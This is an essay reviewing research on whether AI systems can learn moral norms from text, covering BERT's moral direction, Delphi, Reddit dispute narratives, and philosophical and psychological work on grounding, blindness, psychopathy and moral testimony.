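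The best-known result, a correlation of 0.73, is between Jentzsch and colleagues' scores and another measure computed from text, not people's judgements. For that other measure, they took about 20,000 verbs from a model of news articles and ranked them by how closely each was associated with pleasant words (such as "rainbow", "diploma" and "vacation") rather than unpleasant ones (such as "cancer", "poverty" and "vomit"). The test used only the 50 verbs at each end, and choosing such extreme verbs makes a high correlation easier to get.

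The ranking also measures pleasantness more than rightness, and an unpleasant act, such as surgery or a funeral, isn't necessarily wrong. "Brunch", "picnic" and "twinkle" are on the approved list, while "suppurate", "stink" and "miscount" are on the disapproved list. The researchers checked the lists against a lexicon of emotional words, which confirmed the split, but the lexicon covered only 43 of the 100 verbs and doesn't measure morality either.

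Jentzsch and colleagues used the same method to show that text contains stereotypes. They measured how close the question "Was the plumber here today?" was to "Yes, he was" and "Yes, she was". The question was closer to the male answer for plumbers and presidents, and to the female answer for nurses and maids. A rule against murder and a prejudice about plumbers are the same kind of numerical pattern, so anyone who wants to keep one and remove the other has to decide which is which.

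### Killing time, and older books

*The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020) moved from single verbs to phrases. An encoder that processes the whole sentence handles "killing time", one of the Hokkaido group's problem cases, better. From most to least acceptable, the phrases ranked as killing time, killing a killer, killing mosquitoes, killing in general and killing people.

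Other results were odd. Torturing prisoners scored as positive, while eating meat and being vegetarian both scored as negative. Eating animal products (−0.061) scored slightly worse than harming people (−0.058), and stealing money scored better than stealing in general. Schramowski and colleagues question several of these results, although they suggest that "torture myself" might have a positive side in the context of sport.

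They then retrained the encoder on other texts to see whether its judgements would change. The texts included books from 1510 to 1600 and from the following centuries, news from 1987 to 2009, and a mixture of religious books and the constitutions of 193 countries. Schramowski and colleagues report that moral scores differed between periods and kinds of source. The method is attractive for studying the history of norms because people from past centuries can't be surveyed. But each retraining started from an encoder that had already learned from modern websites, so some modern attitudes probably remained. The religious and constitutional texts contained fewer than 170,000 sentences, compared with about 230 million for the nineteenth century, so they provided much less material to replace what the encoder had learned from those websites.

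### A direction for right and wrong

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019), in *BERT has a Moral Compass*, had meanwhile replaced the encoder with a version of BERT. The correlation with the word-association scores rose from 0.73 to 0.88, which suggests that a better model of language also separates approved from disapproved verbs better. They also began to do without the yes and no answers. The 2021 paper developed this second idea into what it calls the "moral direction":

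1. The researchers chose 64 verbs. By a rough count, 24 are friendly or pleasant ("hug", "thank"), 24 are harmful ("murder", "slander") and the other 16 range from "eat" to "steal".
2. They put each verb into the ten questions from the Moral Choice Machine and averaged BERT's lists of numbers for them.
3. They treated the 64 averages as points in space and calculated the direction in which the points differ most from one another. This standard technique is called principal component analysis.
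4. They scored a new phrase by how far along that direction it lies. If **u** is the phrase's list of numbers and **m** is the direction, the score is **u** · **m**, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Dividing by the size of the score for "kill people" puts that act at −1.

This time they compared BERT's scores with people's answers. They put 117 questions such as "Should I steal money?" to 29 volunteers in Darmstadt and to 234 people in ten countries through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They scored each group's answers to a question from −1 (everyone answered no) to 1 (everyone answered yes). BERT's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with those of the Darmstadt group and 0.79 with those of the online group, so they account for about 60% of the variation in people's answers.

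| Act | BERT | Darmstadt | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Stealing money | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Having a gun for self-defence | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

BERT gets most of the signs right, but it puts eating meat almost level with stealing money and hardly approves of helping old people.

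The human answers have problems too. A score of −0.6 means that one in five online participants answered yes to "Should I steal money?", and one in ten said yes to killing people. Nobody in Darmstadt did. The researchers had already removed 48 online participants for failing control questions or giving nearly the same answer throughout, but some of the remaining 234 probably weren't paying attention either. Careless answers limit how well any program can match the average.

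Some of the moral knowledge found in BERT could have come from the researchers' choice of verbs. The calculation uses no labels for good and bad, but if you choose 24 friendly verbs and 24 violent ones, the biggest difference among them is likely to be the one between friendly and violent. Schramowski and colleagues tested the effect of this choice with three random sets of common verbs. Two gave correlations of 0.64 and 0.60 with people's answers, and the third gave −0.01, although it included "kill" and "hit". When they chose a new set of clearly good and bad verbs, the direction hardly changed. So the distinction is in BERT, and quite prominent, but finding it reliably requires already knowing roughly which verbs to choose.

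The moral direction explains 25.64% of the variance among the 64 verbs, although they say it explains "the majority of variance". Most of the differences between the verbs in BERT are therefore due to something else.

A harder test used 966 pairs of sentences that differ only in a morally important detail. In one pair, the speaker shoots a gun at either a paper target or a person standing equally far away. Both sentences contain "shot", so a program can't choose correctly by reacting to that word alone, as it could with the list of verbs. The acceptable version scored higher on the moral direction in 84% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

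### From judging to writing

A model whose judgements of what is wrong match people's can still write something vile, so Schramowski and colleagues used BERT's moral direction to control the output of GPT-2, a language model that writes text one word at a time. At each step, GPT-2 produces a list of likely next words. BERT scores the text so far with each candidate added, and the program removes candidates that bring the score below a threshold, but always keeps at least five so that the sentence can continue.

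One prompt ends mid-sentence, with the speaker 99 percent sure that someone was "being an". Without the filter, GPT-2 tended to continue with an obscenity. With the filter, it wrote about an employee or contractor, and with a stricter threshold, it wrote about an angel.

The researchers ran 100,000 prompts and scored the results with an automatic rating of how rude or disrespectful a text is. With the filter, the chance of getting at least one toxic continuation in several attempts fell from 71% to 31% for prompts that were already toxic, and from 29% to 7% for ordinary prompts. These figures measure conduct, in the limited sense of what a system writes, whereas the correlations measure agreement. The filter didn't change GPT-2 itself, so the obscenities would return if someone switched it off. The rating also covers only politeness, which is one part of morality, so it would miss a fraudulent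 email that was politely worded.

### What Delphi's teachers added

The moral direction gets judgements out of a model that nobody had taught to judge. Delphi's designers did teach theirs. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, describe where its 1.7 million judgements came from:

| Source | Judgements | Content |
|---|---|---|
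| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Everyday situations |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories with a right and a wrong act |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Prejudice and social justice |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Clear-cut moral situations |

Nearly nine-tenths of Delphi's moral training data comes from a single collection. The judges were mostly educated white Americans, who have their own view of what is normal.

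Delphi's designers started from a language model with 11 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The model already had extra training on common-sense questions, because moral judgement often depends on knowing how the world works. For example, you have to know what electricity does to see why a child shouldn't touch an electric socket with a coin. The designers trained the model on moral judgements last. Delphi can answer yes or no, or write out a judgement such as "it's rude" or "it's understandable".

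Explicit judgements supply information that raw accounts often lack. Each one attaches a verdict to an act, so the program doesn't have to guess, for example, whether the joy in a blog post about a theft is the thief's. People can also be asked to judge acts that few bloggers would describe, such as mowing the lawn in the daytime. And the judgements can include the same act in different circumstances. Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on a mixture of plain acts ("speaking") and acts in context ("speaking loudly in a library"). It reached 89.7% accuracy, compared with 87.1% when trained on plain acts alone, even though the mixed training set was a seventh of the size.

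The judgements leave out the story behind each act. A blog post may explain at length why the writer took the money, but most of Delphi's situations are a phrase or a sentence. The judges had to imagine the rest, and two judges may have imagined different things.

With only 0.1% of the training examples, Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy, and the full set added about six points. This is some of the best evidence that the language model had absorbed most of the relevant distinctions before this training. A program can't learn what people think of funerals, libraries and stolen lawnmowers from a thousand or so examples, but it can learn what kind of answer the questioner wants.

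Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not enable language models to fully predict human moral judgement, and that machines need explicit moral teaching. But of the models they compared, only Delphi had been trained on questions from the collection used in the test. A few examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's score from 60.2% to 82.8%, so much of its low initial score must have come from not having been shown how to answer. GPT-4, a much stronger model, scored 79.5% without any examples. Schramowski and colleagues found that GPT-3 matched the majority answer to 86% of their questions after two examples, "Should I kill?" and "Should I love?". Language models have also improved a great deal since then, so the gap between Delphi and GPT-4 is poor evidence about what current models lack.

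Delphi, too, can steer another program. Jiang and colleagues used it to choose among the sentences a story generator proposed. Human raters scored the resulting stories 12% to 31% higher on qualities such as care and fairness than those from the best alternatives, and found the language no worse. Other researchers used Delphi to keep agents in text-based games from taking harmful actions. As with GPT-2, behaviour improved because a separate model judged the system's output.

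### Fifteen dollars or fifteen billion

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021, and the public soon asked it questions that its designers had not anticipated. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* lists Delphi's verdicts on buying Christmas presents for one's children. Spending $15 was reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million were both okay, and only $15 billion was wasteful. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi called becoming a robot bad but becoming a cyborg acceptable. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers' admission that Delphi struggled with lawbreaking, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry. Delphi also gave visitors racist and sexist answers, and some in favour of genocide. Within days the site carried a disclaimer, and soon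 afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes before they could ask anything.

These failures are compatible with 92.8% accuracy. By the time Jiang and colleagues revised their original paper, people had sent the site more than four million queries. If the queries had resembled the test questions, about 290,000 of the answers would have been wrong. Many visitors also asked about strange things on purpose to find mistakes. Delphi handled ordinary changes of context well. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations of varying complexity, and whenever an added detail made people more or less approving, Delphi's answer moved in the same direction. It also matched the size of the change in 74.5% of cases.

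The test measured agreement with people on situations the researchers had thought up. The Christmas presents example is about consistency, which anyone can check without knowing the right answer. Whether or not $15 million is a reasonable sum to spend on presents, it is hard to think of a principle that would justify judging it the same as $15,000.

In a more systematic experiment, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, or about 105. The groups it disagreed about most often included poor people, homeless people and people from North Korea. When the wording changed from "have the right" to "should have the right", Delphi disagreed with 0.2% of the statements, or about 16.

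Jiang and colleagues treat every disagreement as bias, though they also see a tension between the world as it is and as it ought to be. "People from North Korea have the right to…" can be a claim about international law or about what happens in North Korea. If it is the second, disagreeing with it may be correct. A program that learned from ordinary English would have been trained on both uses. This is again the difference between descriptive and injunctive norms, because "have" can express either. The disagreements that remained after the wording was changed to "should" are harder to excuse.

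What counts as a moral judgement also matters. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that Delphi's answers include medical advice (drinking soy milk is bad if you are allergic to it) and religious rules (Mormons shouldn't drink coffee). Jiang and colleagues say they deliberately included a wide range of judgements because some psychologists see no coherent distinction between moral norms and social conventions, but this means that a single accuracy figure covers serious wrongs, etiquette and medical advice.

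### Two repairs

Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of correcting Delphi. For Delphi+, they collected questions that Delphi had got wrong on the public site, asked crowdworkers for better answers and added those to the training data. Delphi+ disagreed with 0.7% of the statements about human rights, down from 1.3%, and with 0.1% of the "should" versions, down from 0.2%. Although crowdworkers gave the new answers, the researchers' own values still influenced the training because they chose which questions to ask.

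The other repair adds written rules. Suppose someone asks about "mass genocide in the name of the greater good":

1. The program makes paraphrases of the request and splits it into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. Delphi judges each paraphrase and part separately. Genocide comes out negative and the greater good positive.
3. A set of ten moral principles supplies further judgements. "Do not kill" applies here, and it gives a negative one.
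4. The program connects all these judgements in a graph that records which of them contradict each other. It then looks for the set of judgements that satisfies as many of the logical constraints as possible, and discards the ones that don't fit.

If Delphi rates one phrasing as acceptable and the others as wrong, the program overrides the acceptable rating. This directly reduces inconsistency, and someone can inspect the graph to see which judgement decided the outcome, much as Rzepka and Araki could read the sentences about the pets. It won't help where Delphi makes the same mistake in every phrasing, unless one of the ten principles covers the case. The principles also bring back the problem with "harm" in Asimov's laws, because the program has to recognise that "genocide" is a kind of killing before it can apply the rule.

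### One side of the story

Accounts of real disputes are longer than Delphi's phrases, and usually one of the parties writes them. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters reply with a code (the author is to blame, the other person is, everyone is or nobody is) and often give their reasons. The verdict in the comment with the most votes becomes the verdict on the post. This material is close to ideal for learning norms from accounts because it has the detail of a blog post and an explicit judgement.

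Xi and Singh (2023), in *Moral Sparks in Social Media Narratives*, studied what the commenters react to. Many commenters copy a sentence from the post before answering it, and Xi and Singh treat these quoted sentences as the ones that prompted the judgement. They collected 24,672 posts and 175,988 comments that quote from them. Commenters quoted about one sentence in five.

To find out what sets those sentences apart, Xi and Singh matched each sentence with similar events in ATOMIC, the collection of common-sense knowledge, which also lists how people tend to see someone who does each thing. For instance, people see someone who forces others as controlling or aggressive. Sentences that suggested a character flaw, such as immaturity or rudeness, were more likely to be quoted, and they increased blame, while traits that evoke sympathy reduced it. Background facts, such as when something happened,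 tended not to be quoted.

Commenters judge people as well as acts. A program that treated each verdict as a judgement of the act alone would sometimes learn the wrong rule. For example, commenters may blame a man for refusing to lend his car because he is rude, not because they think it is wrong to refuse.

The evidence is indirect because the traits come from an automatic match with ATOMIC, not from asking the commenters what they thought of anyone. Xi and Singh also checked 500 comments by hand and found that their program had identified verdicts with 5% false positives and 6% false negatives. Errors of that size would make the pattern less clear but are unlikely to have created it.

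The narrator strongly influences who seems rude. Xi and Singh note that a post's author is both the storyteller and a character, and can sway readers with statements that look objective. They cite earlier studies in which a positive tone reduced blame and young and male authors were more likely to receive a negative verdict, though an author's tone, age and gender don't change what they did.

A language model could therefore agree with the forum very often by picking up the same cues, and its score would look like moral competence. The answers may also have been in its training data. Xi and Singh describe datasets that other researchers built from the forum's norms, including Social Chemistry and Moral Stories, which supplied almost all of Delphi's training data.

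A fairly easy remedy for both problems is to write a new dispute twice, once by each party, with the same facts. The flatmate would write that someone went through his drawer and stole his money. The borrower would write that he borrowed some cash for the train because his mother was ill, and that his flatmate overreacted. A model that blames the borrower in the first version and the flatmate in the second has learned to side with whoever is writing.

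## Can written experience replace a body?

Many of the people who judge disputes on Reddit have shared a flat, missed a train or looked after a sick parent. A language model has only read about such things. Rzepka and Araki think that reading may be enough, and they built up an argument for this over several papers. Rzepka and colleagues supplied the first part in 2009 and Rzepka and Araki most of the rest in 2014. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

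1. To behave well, a machine needs experience of what acts lead to.
2. Machines can't get enough of it first hand, because they can't yet fully perceive the world.
3. People get a vast amount of their experience from others. Children draw morals from their parents' stories, and adults hear about events, read about them or see them on television.
4. It is possible to reason about something without perceiving it. A blind person can reason about red lights, and a deaf person knows that loud noise can cause trouble.
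5. Written accounts record what acts led to and how people felt about it.
6. So a machine can borrow the experience it needs from accounts.

This was partly a reply to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others, who thought that a truly intelligent robot would have to interact with the real world. Rzepka and Araki agree that experience of interacting with the world is crucial, but they think the experience can be someone else's.

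Rzepka and Araki also offer text partly as a stopgap. In *Web-Based Five Senses Input Simulation* (2013), they returned to their complaint from ten years earlier that sensors weren't ready to give a machine the five senses. In 2015 they wrote that text could replace or supplement physical perception until artificial senses can learn from the real world. They admitted that descriptions alone don't guarantee safety in the meantime, because a malicious person could convince a robot with poor vision that the baby in the cradle is an old doll to throw away.

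A better camera would help the robot with the baby, but the robot still wouldn't know what a burn feels like. With a temperature sensor, it can detect a hot stove and pull its hand back without feeling pain. Text therefore has to make up for missing feelings as well as missing senses, and engineers have a much clearer idea of how to give a robot sight than how to make it feel shame.

### What people learn from gossip

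The easiest part of the argument to defend is that people learn from other people's experience. *Gossip as Cultural Learning* (Baumeister, Zhang and Vohs, 2004) gives the example of playing in the street. Children can't safely learn about traffic by trial and error, and few of them will see another child get run over. So parents tell them about a child who played in the street and never walked again.

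To find out whether gossip works in a similar way, Baumeister and colleagues asked 58 psychology students for the most interesting gossip they had heard in the past week, month and year. The students supplied 172 stories and said 64% of these had taught them something they could apply to their own lives. Of the 88 lessons the researchers could classify, 82 were general, such as "Don't be a hypocrite", and six concerned a particular person.

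The more negative emotions students reported about a story, the more likely they were to say that they had learned from it. Their emotions didn't depend on whether the story made its subject look bad. The link with learning is encouraging for a program that looks for norms where people express strong feelings, although the students were rating their own learning. They had also chosen the most interesting gossip they knew, and Baumeister and colleagues point out that this may have raised the figure.

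Many of the lessons aren't moral, though. "People usually find out what you try to hide" is as useful to a thief as to anyone else. "Don't drink in the dorm" might mean that drinking there is wrong or only that students get caught. A machine that learned from gossip as these students did would pick up norms mixed with advice on staying out of trouble, and it would need a way to tell them apart.

The students also had help that a program lacks. About 85% of the stories were about people they knew, so they could often fill in the background or notice that a story sounded unlikely. Baumeister and colleagues cite research on conversations in which listeners who didn't challenge gossip immediately never challenged it later. They regard this as an advantage because it helps information spread, but it would also help false information spread.

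### Pinocchio and the cherry tree

Baumeister and colleagues expected stories about broken rules to be the most instructive, because a story in which everyone obeys the law may not reveal what the law is. This seems right for learning that a norm exists, but an experiment in *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (Lee, Talwar and colleagues, 2014) suggests that such stories may do little to make children follow it.

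In the experiment, 268 Canadian children aged three to seven each guessed what a toy was from its sound. The experimenter then put out a toy whose sound gave no clue, told the child not to look, and left the room for a minute. Hidden cameras showed that 198 of the children peeked. When the experimenter came back, she read the child a story and asked whether they had peeked.

Some children heard "The Tortoise and the Hare", which has nothing to do with lying. Others heard "Pinocchio", "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" (in which the wolf eats the boy) or the legend of George Washington, who admits to cutting down a cherry tree and receives his father's praise. Only the Washington story significantly changed the odds that a child who had peeked would admit it, making them 3.13 times as high as after the tortoise story (margin of error 1.42 to 6.92).

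Lee and colleagues put the fall in lying among children who heard about Washington at about 18%, which they call modest. They also describe these children as more than three times less likely to lie, but this misreads the odds ratio. When lying is common, the odds ratio looks much larger than the change in how many children lie.

They then gave 60 more children a version in which Washington lies and his father takes away his axe. These children didn't differ significantly from the ones who heard about the tortoise, so Lee and colleagues conclude that praise for honesty works better than punishment for lying. They compared each version with the tortoise story but not with each other, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion. They also note that they tested only the immediate effect, and that the experimenter had explicitly told the children to be like George Washington.

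The experimenter had checked that the children followed the plot, so those who lied after hearing "Pinocchio" presumably understood what happens to Pinocchio when he lies. For the Hokkaido programs, "Pinocchio" would be an excellent source, because a humiliating consequence immediately follows a lie. A program could learn from it that lying is wrong, even though the story had no measurable effect on how the children who heard it behaved.

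### Red lights and grey elephants

The example of the blind person and the red light has a long history. The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow but might believe that "yellow" was a texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested what people born blind know about the look of animals. They asked 20 blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour, and compared the two groups' piles. They also measured how easily sighted people put each feature into words, with a score that is higher when people use the same few words:

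| Feature | Agreement between blind and sighted groups (correlation) | Ease of putting it into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Kim and colleagues think that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers. This works less well for colour, because related animals can differ in colour, as swans and crows do. Blind participants did worst on colour, and they tended to put related animals together when sorting by it, which sighted participants did not. If they had learned mainly by remembering what sighted people told them, they should have done best on colour, since "elephants are grey" is easy to say and remember.

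Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) analysed a large collection of subtitles and objected that sighted people's everyday language may be of little help in learning the colours of animals. Sighted people can name an elephant's colour when a researcher asks, but they rarely have a reason to mention it. If this is right, blind people could still learn from descriptions, and they know less about colour because they seldom hear it described. This would be a problem for learning from written accounts in general, since writers also leave out what they expect readers to know.

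Both explanations allow that people can learn a great deal about what they have never seen. The red light is a better example of this than the elephant. In *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, Rosen reports on a later study by Bedny's group, in which blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that a stop sign is red. But they understood equally well that two stop signs probably have the same colour and two cars may not, because the colour of a stop sign has a purpose. That purpose is what matters for crossing the road safely. Perhaps a machine could similarly learn what an apology is for without ever feeling sorry.

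However, a blind person has a body and several other senses. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* points out that people can learn size and shape by touch as well as by sight. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, researchers asked blind and sighted people to express words in silent gestures. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but just as often for objects that people do handle. For "banana", for example, both groups might begin by pretending to peel one.

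A blind pedestrian has bumped into things, felt pain and been afraid, and so has a fairly good idea of what a car could do to them. They can use that experience to make sense of the little they have to learn from other people's descriptions, whereas a program that learns only from text would have to learn everything that way.

Even when blind people know a visual fact, they may not use it as sighted people do. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but didn't take colour into account when sorting the same items into groups. Similarly, a machine might correctly answer that an act would humiliate someone, but give the humiliation no weight when planning what to do.

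### A dictionary and an octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them stand for. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, thinks language models trained on text are pretty close to this position, since they represent a word by the other words that occur with it or in similar contexts.

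Harnad's solution was to connect some basic words directly with what the senses detect and build the rest from those. Someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes". People understand written accounts of other people's experiences in a similar way. If you have lost something you loved and been ashamed of a mistake, you can understand an account of a bankruptcy without having gone bankrupt. But the description of a zebra wouldn't help someone who had never encountered a horse or a stripe.

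Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and gets so good at predicting the replies that it can cut in and pose as one of them. It handles small talk easily. Then an angry bear chases the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick and can't help. Bender and Koller take meaning to involve what speakers intend to communicate, and they conclude that a system can't learn it from the form of language alone.

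The octopus has read only two people's messages, though, while a language model has read about bears, sticks and weapons in many contexts. Current models give sensible enough advice about bears, so the argument is a poor guide to what they can write, although this doesn't settle whether they mean anything by it.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a middle position. People have already connected their words with the world, and text contains the results. A language model uses those connections without having any of its own, so it avoids the problem of connecting words with the world instead of solving it. This should work only where the training text has enough accurate and consistent examples. If so, a model's moral knowledge should be most reliable for common, much-discussed conduct, such as lying to spare someone's feelings, and least reliable for conduct that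 people rarely write about.

How much grounding a machine needs also depends on its job. If a parent asks a text-based adviser whether to leave a baby alone in the bath, the parent has already identified the baby and the bath. The adviser can rely on that and on what people have written about babies. A robot has to identify the baby itself. Rzepka and Araki imagine mischievous users who teach a robot vacuum cleaner to call dust "people". The robot could then apply a sound norm against killing people to dust, conclude that cleaning is killing, and refuse to work.

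Some philosophers have held that thought requires the senses. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* traces the idea to Aristotle, who claimed that nobody can think without mental images, and notes that people born blind seem to be a counterexample. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), David Chalmers goes further and argues that a "pure thinker" with no senses at all could in principle exist and think about mathematics, for instance. He concludes that language models' lack of senses doesn't prove they can't think, though he doesn't claim that they do. He also accepts considerable limits on what a pure thinker could think about. Such a thinker might grasp that people should treat like cases alike, but it is much less clear how well it could understand that fire hurts.

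### How language models rate a flower

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured which parts of human concepts language models match. They used ratings that thousands of people had given to about 4,400 words. Some ratings were for how good or bad something is, how exciting it is, or how easy it is to imagine. Others were for how much people experience it through each of six senses, or by moving each of five parts of the body. For example, people rated how much they experience a flower by smelling it and how much by using their torso.

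The researchers gave four models the same instructions. They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that it did:

| Model | Trained on | Non-sensory scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
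| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The most important scale for learning norms is the one for good and bad, and the models did very well on it. GPT-3.5 had learned only from text, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with people's average ratings. The models did poorly on movement, and one of the explanations Xu and colleagues offer is that people constantly write about whether things are good or bad but seldom describe what their torso is doing. A program can probably judge theft well enough without knowing what movements it involves.

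The sense most relevant to morality is probably interoception, the perception of sensations inside one's own body, such as a racing heart or a sick feeling in the stomach. Three of the models were far from human ratings of interoception, while GPT-4 was close. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on scales connected with sight, which suggests that training on images helped. But companies reveal little about how they train their models, and GPT-4 may also have improved for other reasons. It is hard to see how images alone would have taught it much about interoception, since they don't record what a person feels inside their body.

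These four models are old, but *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports a similar problem in newer ones. It tested 21 language models on two tasks from cognitive science in which people list the properties a word brings to mind. For abstract words, the models' answers differed consistently from people's in how they drew on bodily, emotional and social experience. The paper also cites evidence that people rely on inner sensations more for emotion words than for other abstract words. If so, models may differ from people more than usual on words such as "guilt" and "shame", which are among the best signs of wrongdoing.

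The researchers found features related to sensation, inner states and social life inside one family of models, so these models may contain more of this information than they use when they list properties. Even perfect answers would show only that a model can report how people experience things, because a model could score "panic" correctly for inner sensation without ever feeling panic.

### Knowing that pain is bad

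The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. He argued that she learns something new when she first sees red. Suppose a second scientist has never felt pain or any other kind of suffering, but has read everything people have written about it. She knows that people in pain scream, beg for it to stop and agree to dangerous operations to get rid of it. She therefore has overwhelming evidence that she shouldn't pour boiling water on someone's hand.

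It seems possible to know that pain is bad without having felt it. Most people who have never had a kidney stone are still confident that causing one would be cruel. But they have felt other pains, just as someone who is told that a zebra looks like a striped horse has already seen a horse. Nobody has ever learned about suffering from words alone, so there is no human case that tests whether words would be enough.

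The scientist might still be missing something important. On one view, pain is bad because of how it feels. She would then know that pain is bad without knowing first-hand what makes it bad, like someone who knows from reviews that a film is frightening. This could also affect her judgement. She could look up how childbirth compares with a broken leg, but if nobody had described an injury, she would have to infer how much it hurts from what kind of injury it is. Kim and colleagues' blind participants inferred animals' colours in a similar way, and they were often wrong.

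Rzepka and Araki see an advantage in machines without feelings of their own. They argue that a program doesn't avoid inconvenient viewpoints as people do, because its maker controls how it uses feelings. A judge who can't get frightened or hungry would avoid some mistakes, but people's accounts already contain the effects of their fear and hunger. A program that learns from them can therefore acquire the resulting biases without feeling either.

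### Knowing that theft is wrong and not minding

People with psychopathic traits provide some indirect evidence about whether moral knowledge depends on moral feeling. They typically feel little guilt or sympathy, but they have grown up hearing other people praise and condemn actions. If feeling were necessary for telling right from wrong, we would expect them to be bad at it.

In early research in the 1990s, the psychologist James Blair asked offenders about moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people think that hitting would be wrong even if no rule forbade it, while talking in class is wrong only because of the rule. The psychopathic offenders tended not to make this distinction, which suggested that their moral judgment was impaired. But they treated both kinds of act as seriously wrong, as prisoners might also do if they wanted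 to make a good impression.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed this incentive in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012). They told 109 prisoners that people consider half of the acts on a list wrong even without a rule, then asked them to identify those acts, so calling everything wrong no longer helped. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did, but intelligence and some components of psychopathy did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to claim that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

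That is weaker than showing that they can. The prisoners also had to say which acts other people consider wrong, so they could answer correctly without agreeing. This makes the task a good match for the Hokkaido programs and Delphi, which also predict other people's verdicts. Someone with little guilt or sympathy seems able to learn to predict those verdicts fairly well.

But psychopathic people have bodies. They feel physical pain, get angry when someone cheats them and know what they want. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that a learner can do without sympathy, but almost none to the idea that it can do without any feelings at all. It also gives little reassurance that a learner without sympathy would behave well, since all 109 participants were in prison.

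### Taking someone's word for it

A program that learns norms from accounts relies on what philosophers call moral testimony, which means believing that something is right or wrong because someone else says so. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat. When a friend she trusts tells her that eating meat is wrong, she believes the friend without thinking about the reasons.

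Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks she lacks moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, and work out the verdict from the reasons. They can also do this for similar cases they haven't been told about. Eleanor can't say whether it would also be wrong to eat an oyster, or an animal that had died of old age. Hills thinks we have good reason to aim for understanding and not just knowledge, because acting well includes acting for the right reasons.

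Paulina Sliwa replied in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that people ask each other for moral advice all the time, and often should. If you have to decide whether to report a colleague who once cheated you, a friend may judge the case better than you can. Sliwa sees nothing wrong with relying on moral testimony in itself. When it seems strange, that is often because the person shouldn't have needed to ask. We would worry about an adult who had to ask whether stealing is wrong because they didn't already know, but asking would be an improvement.

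Sliwa's reply works well for people, who already have a lot of moral knowledge and need help with only a few questions. A program that learns from accounts has to get all its moral knowledge from them, including that stealing is wrong. It also needs some way to determine whose accounts to trust. Eleanor can choose a friend whose judgement has been good in the past, but a program that counts blog posts usually has no information about the people who wrote them.

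However, accounts often contain reasons as well as verdicts. The flatmate calls the borrower a thief and also says that the money was for his rent. A program that only counts angry words ignores the reasons. It can show the sentences behind its verdict, as the Hokkaido programs could, but this explains why it reached the verdict, not why the act is wrong. A language model also learns from the reasons, so it has a better chance of acquiring the abilities that Hills describes.

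### Verdicts, reasons and motives

Predicting a verdict, understanding it and being moved by it therefore don't always occur together. Eleanor can state a verdict that she doesn't understand, and a psychopathic prisoner may identify wrongs without caring about them. The evidence that text is enough is different for prediction, understanding and motivation.

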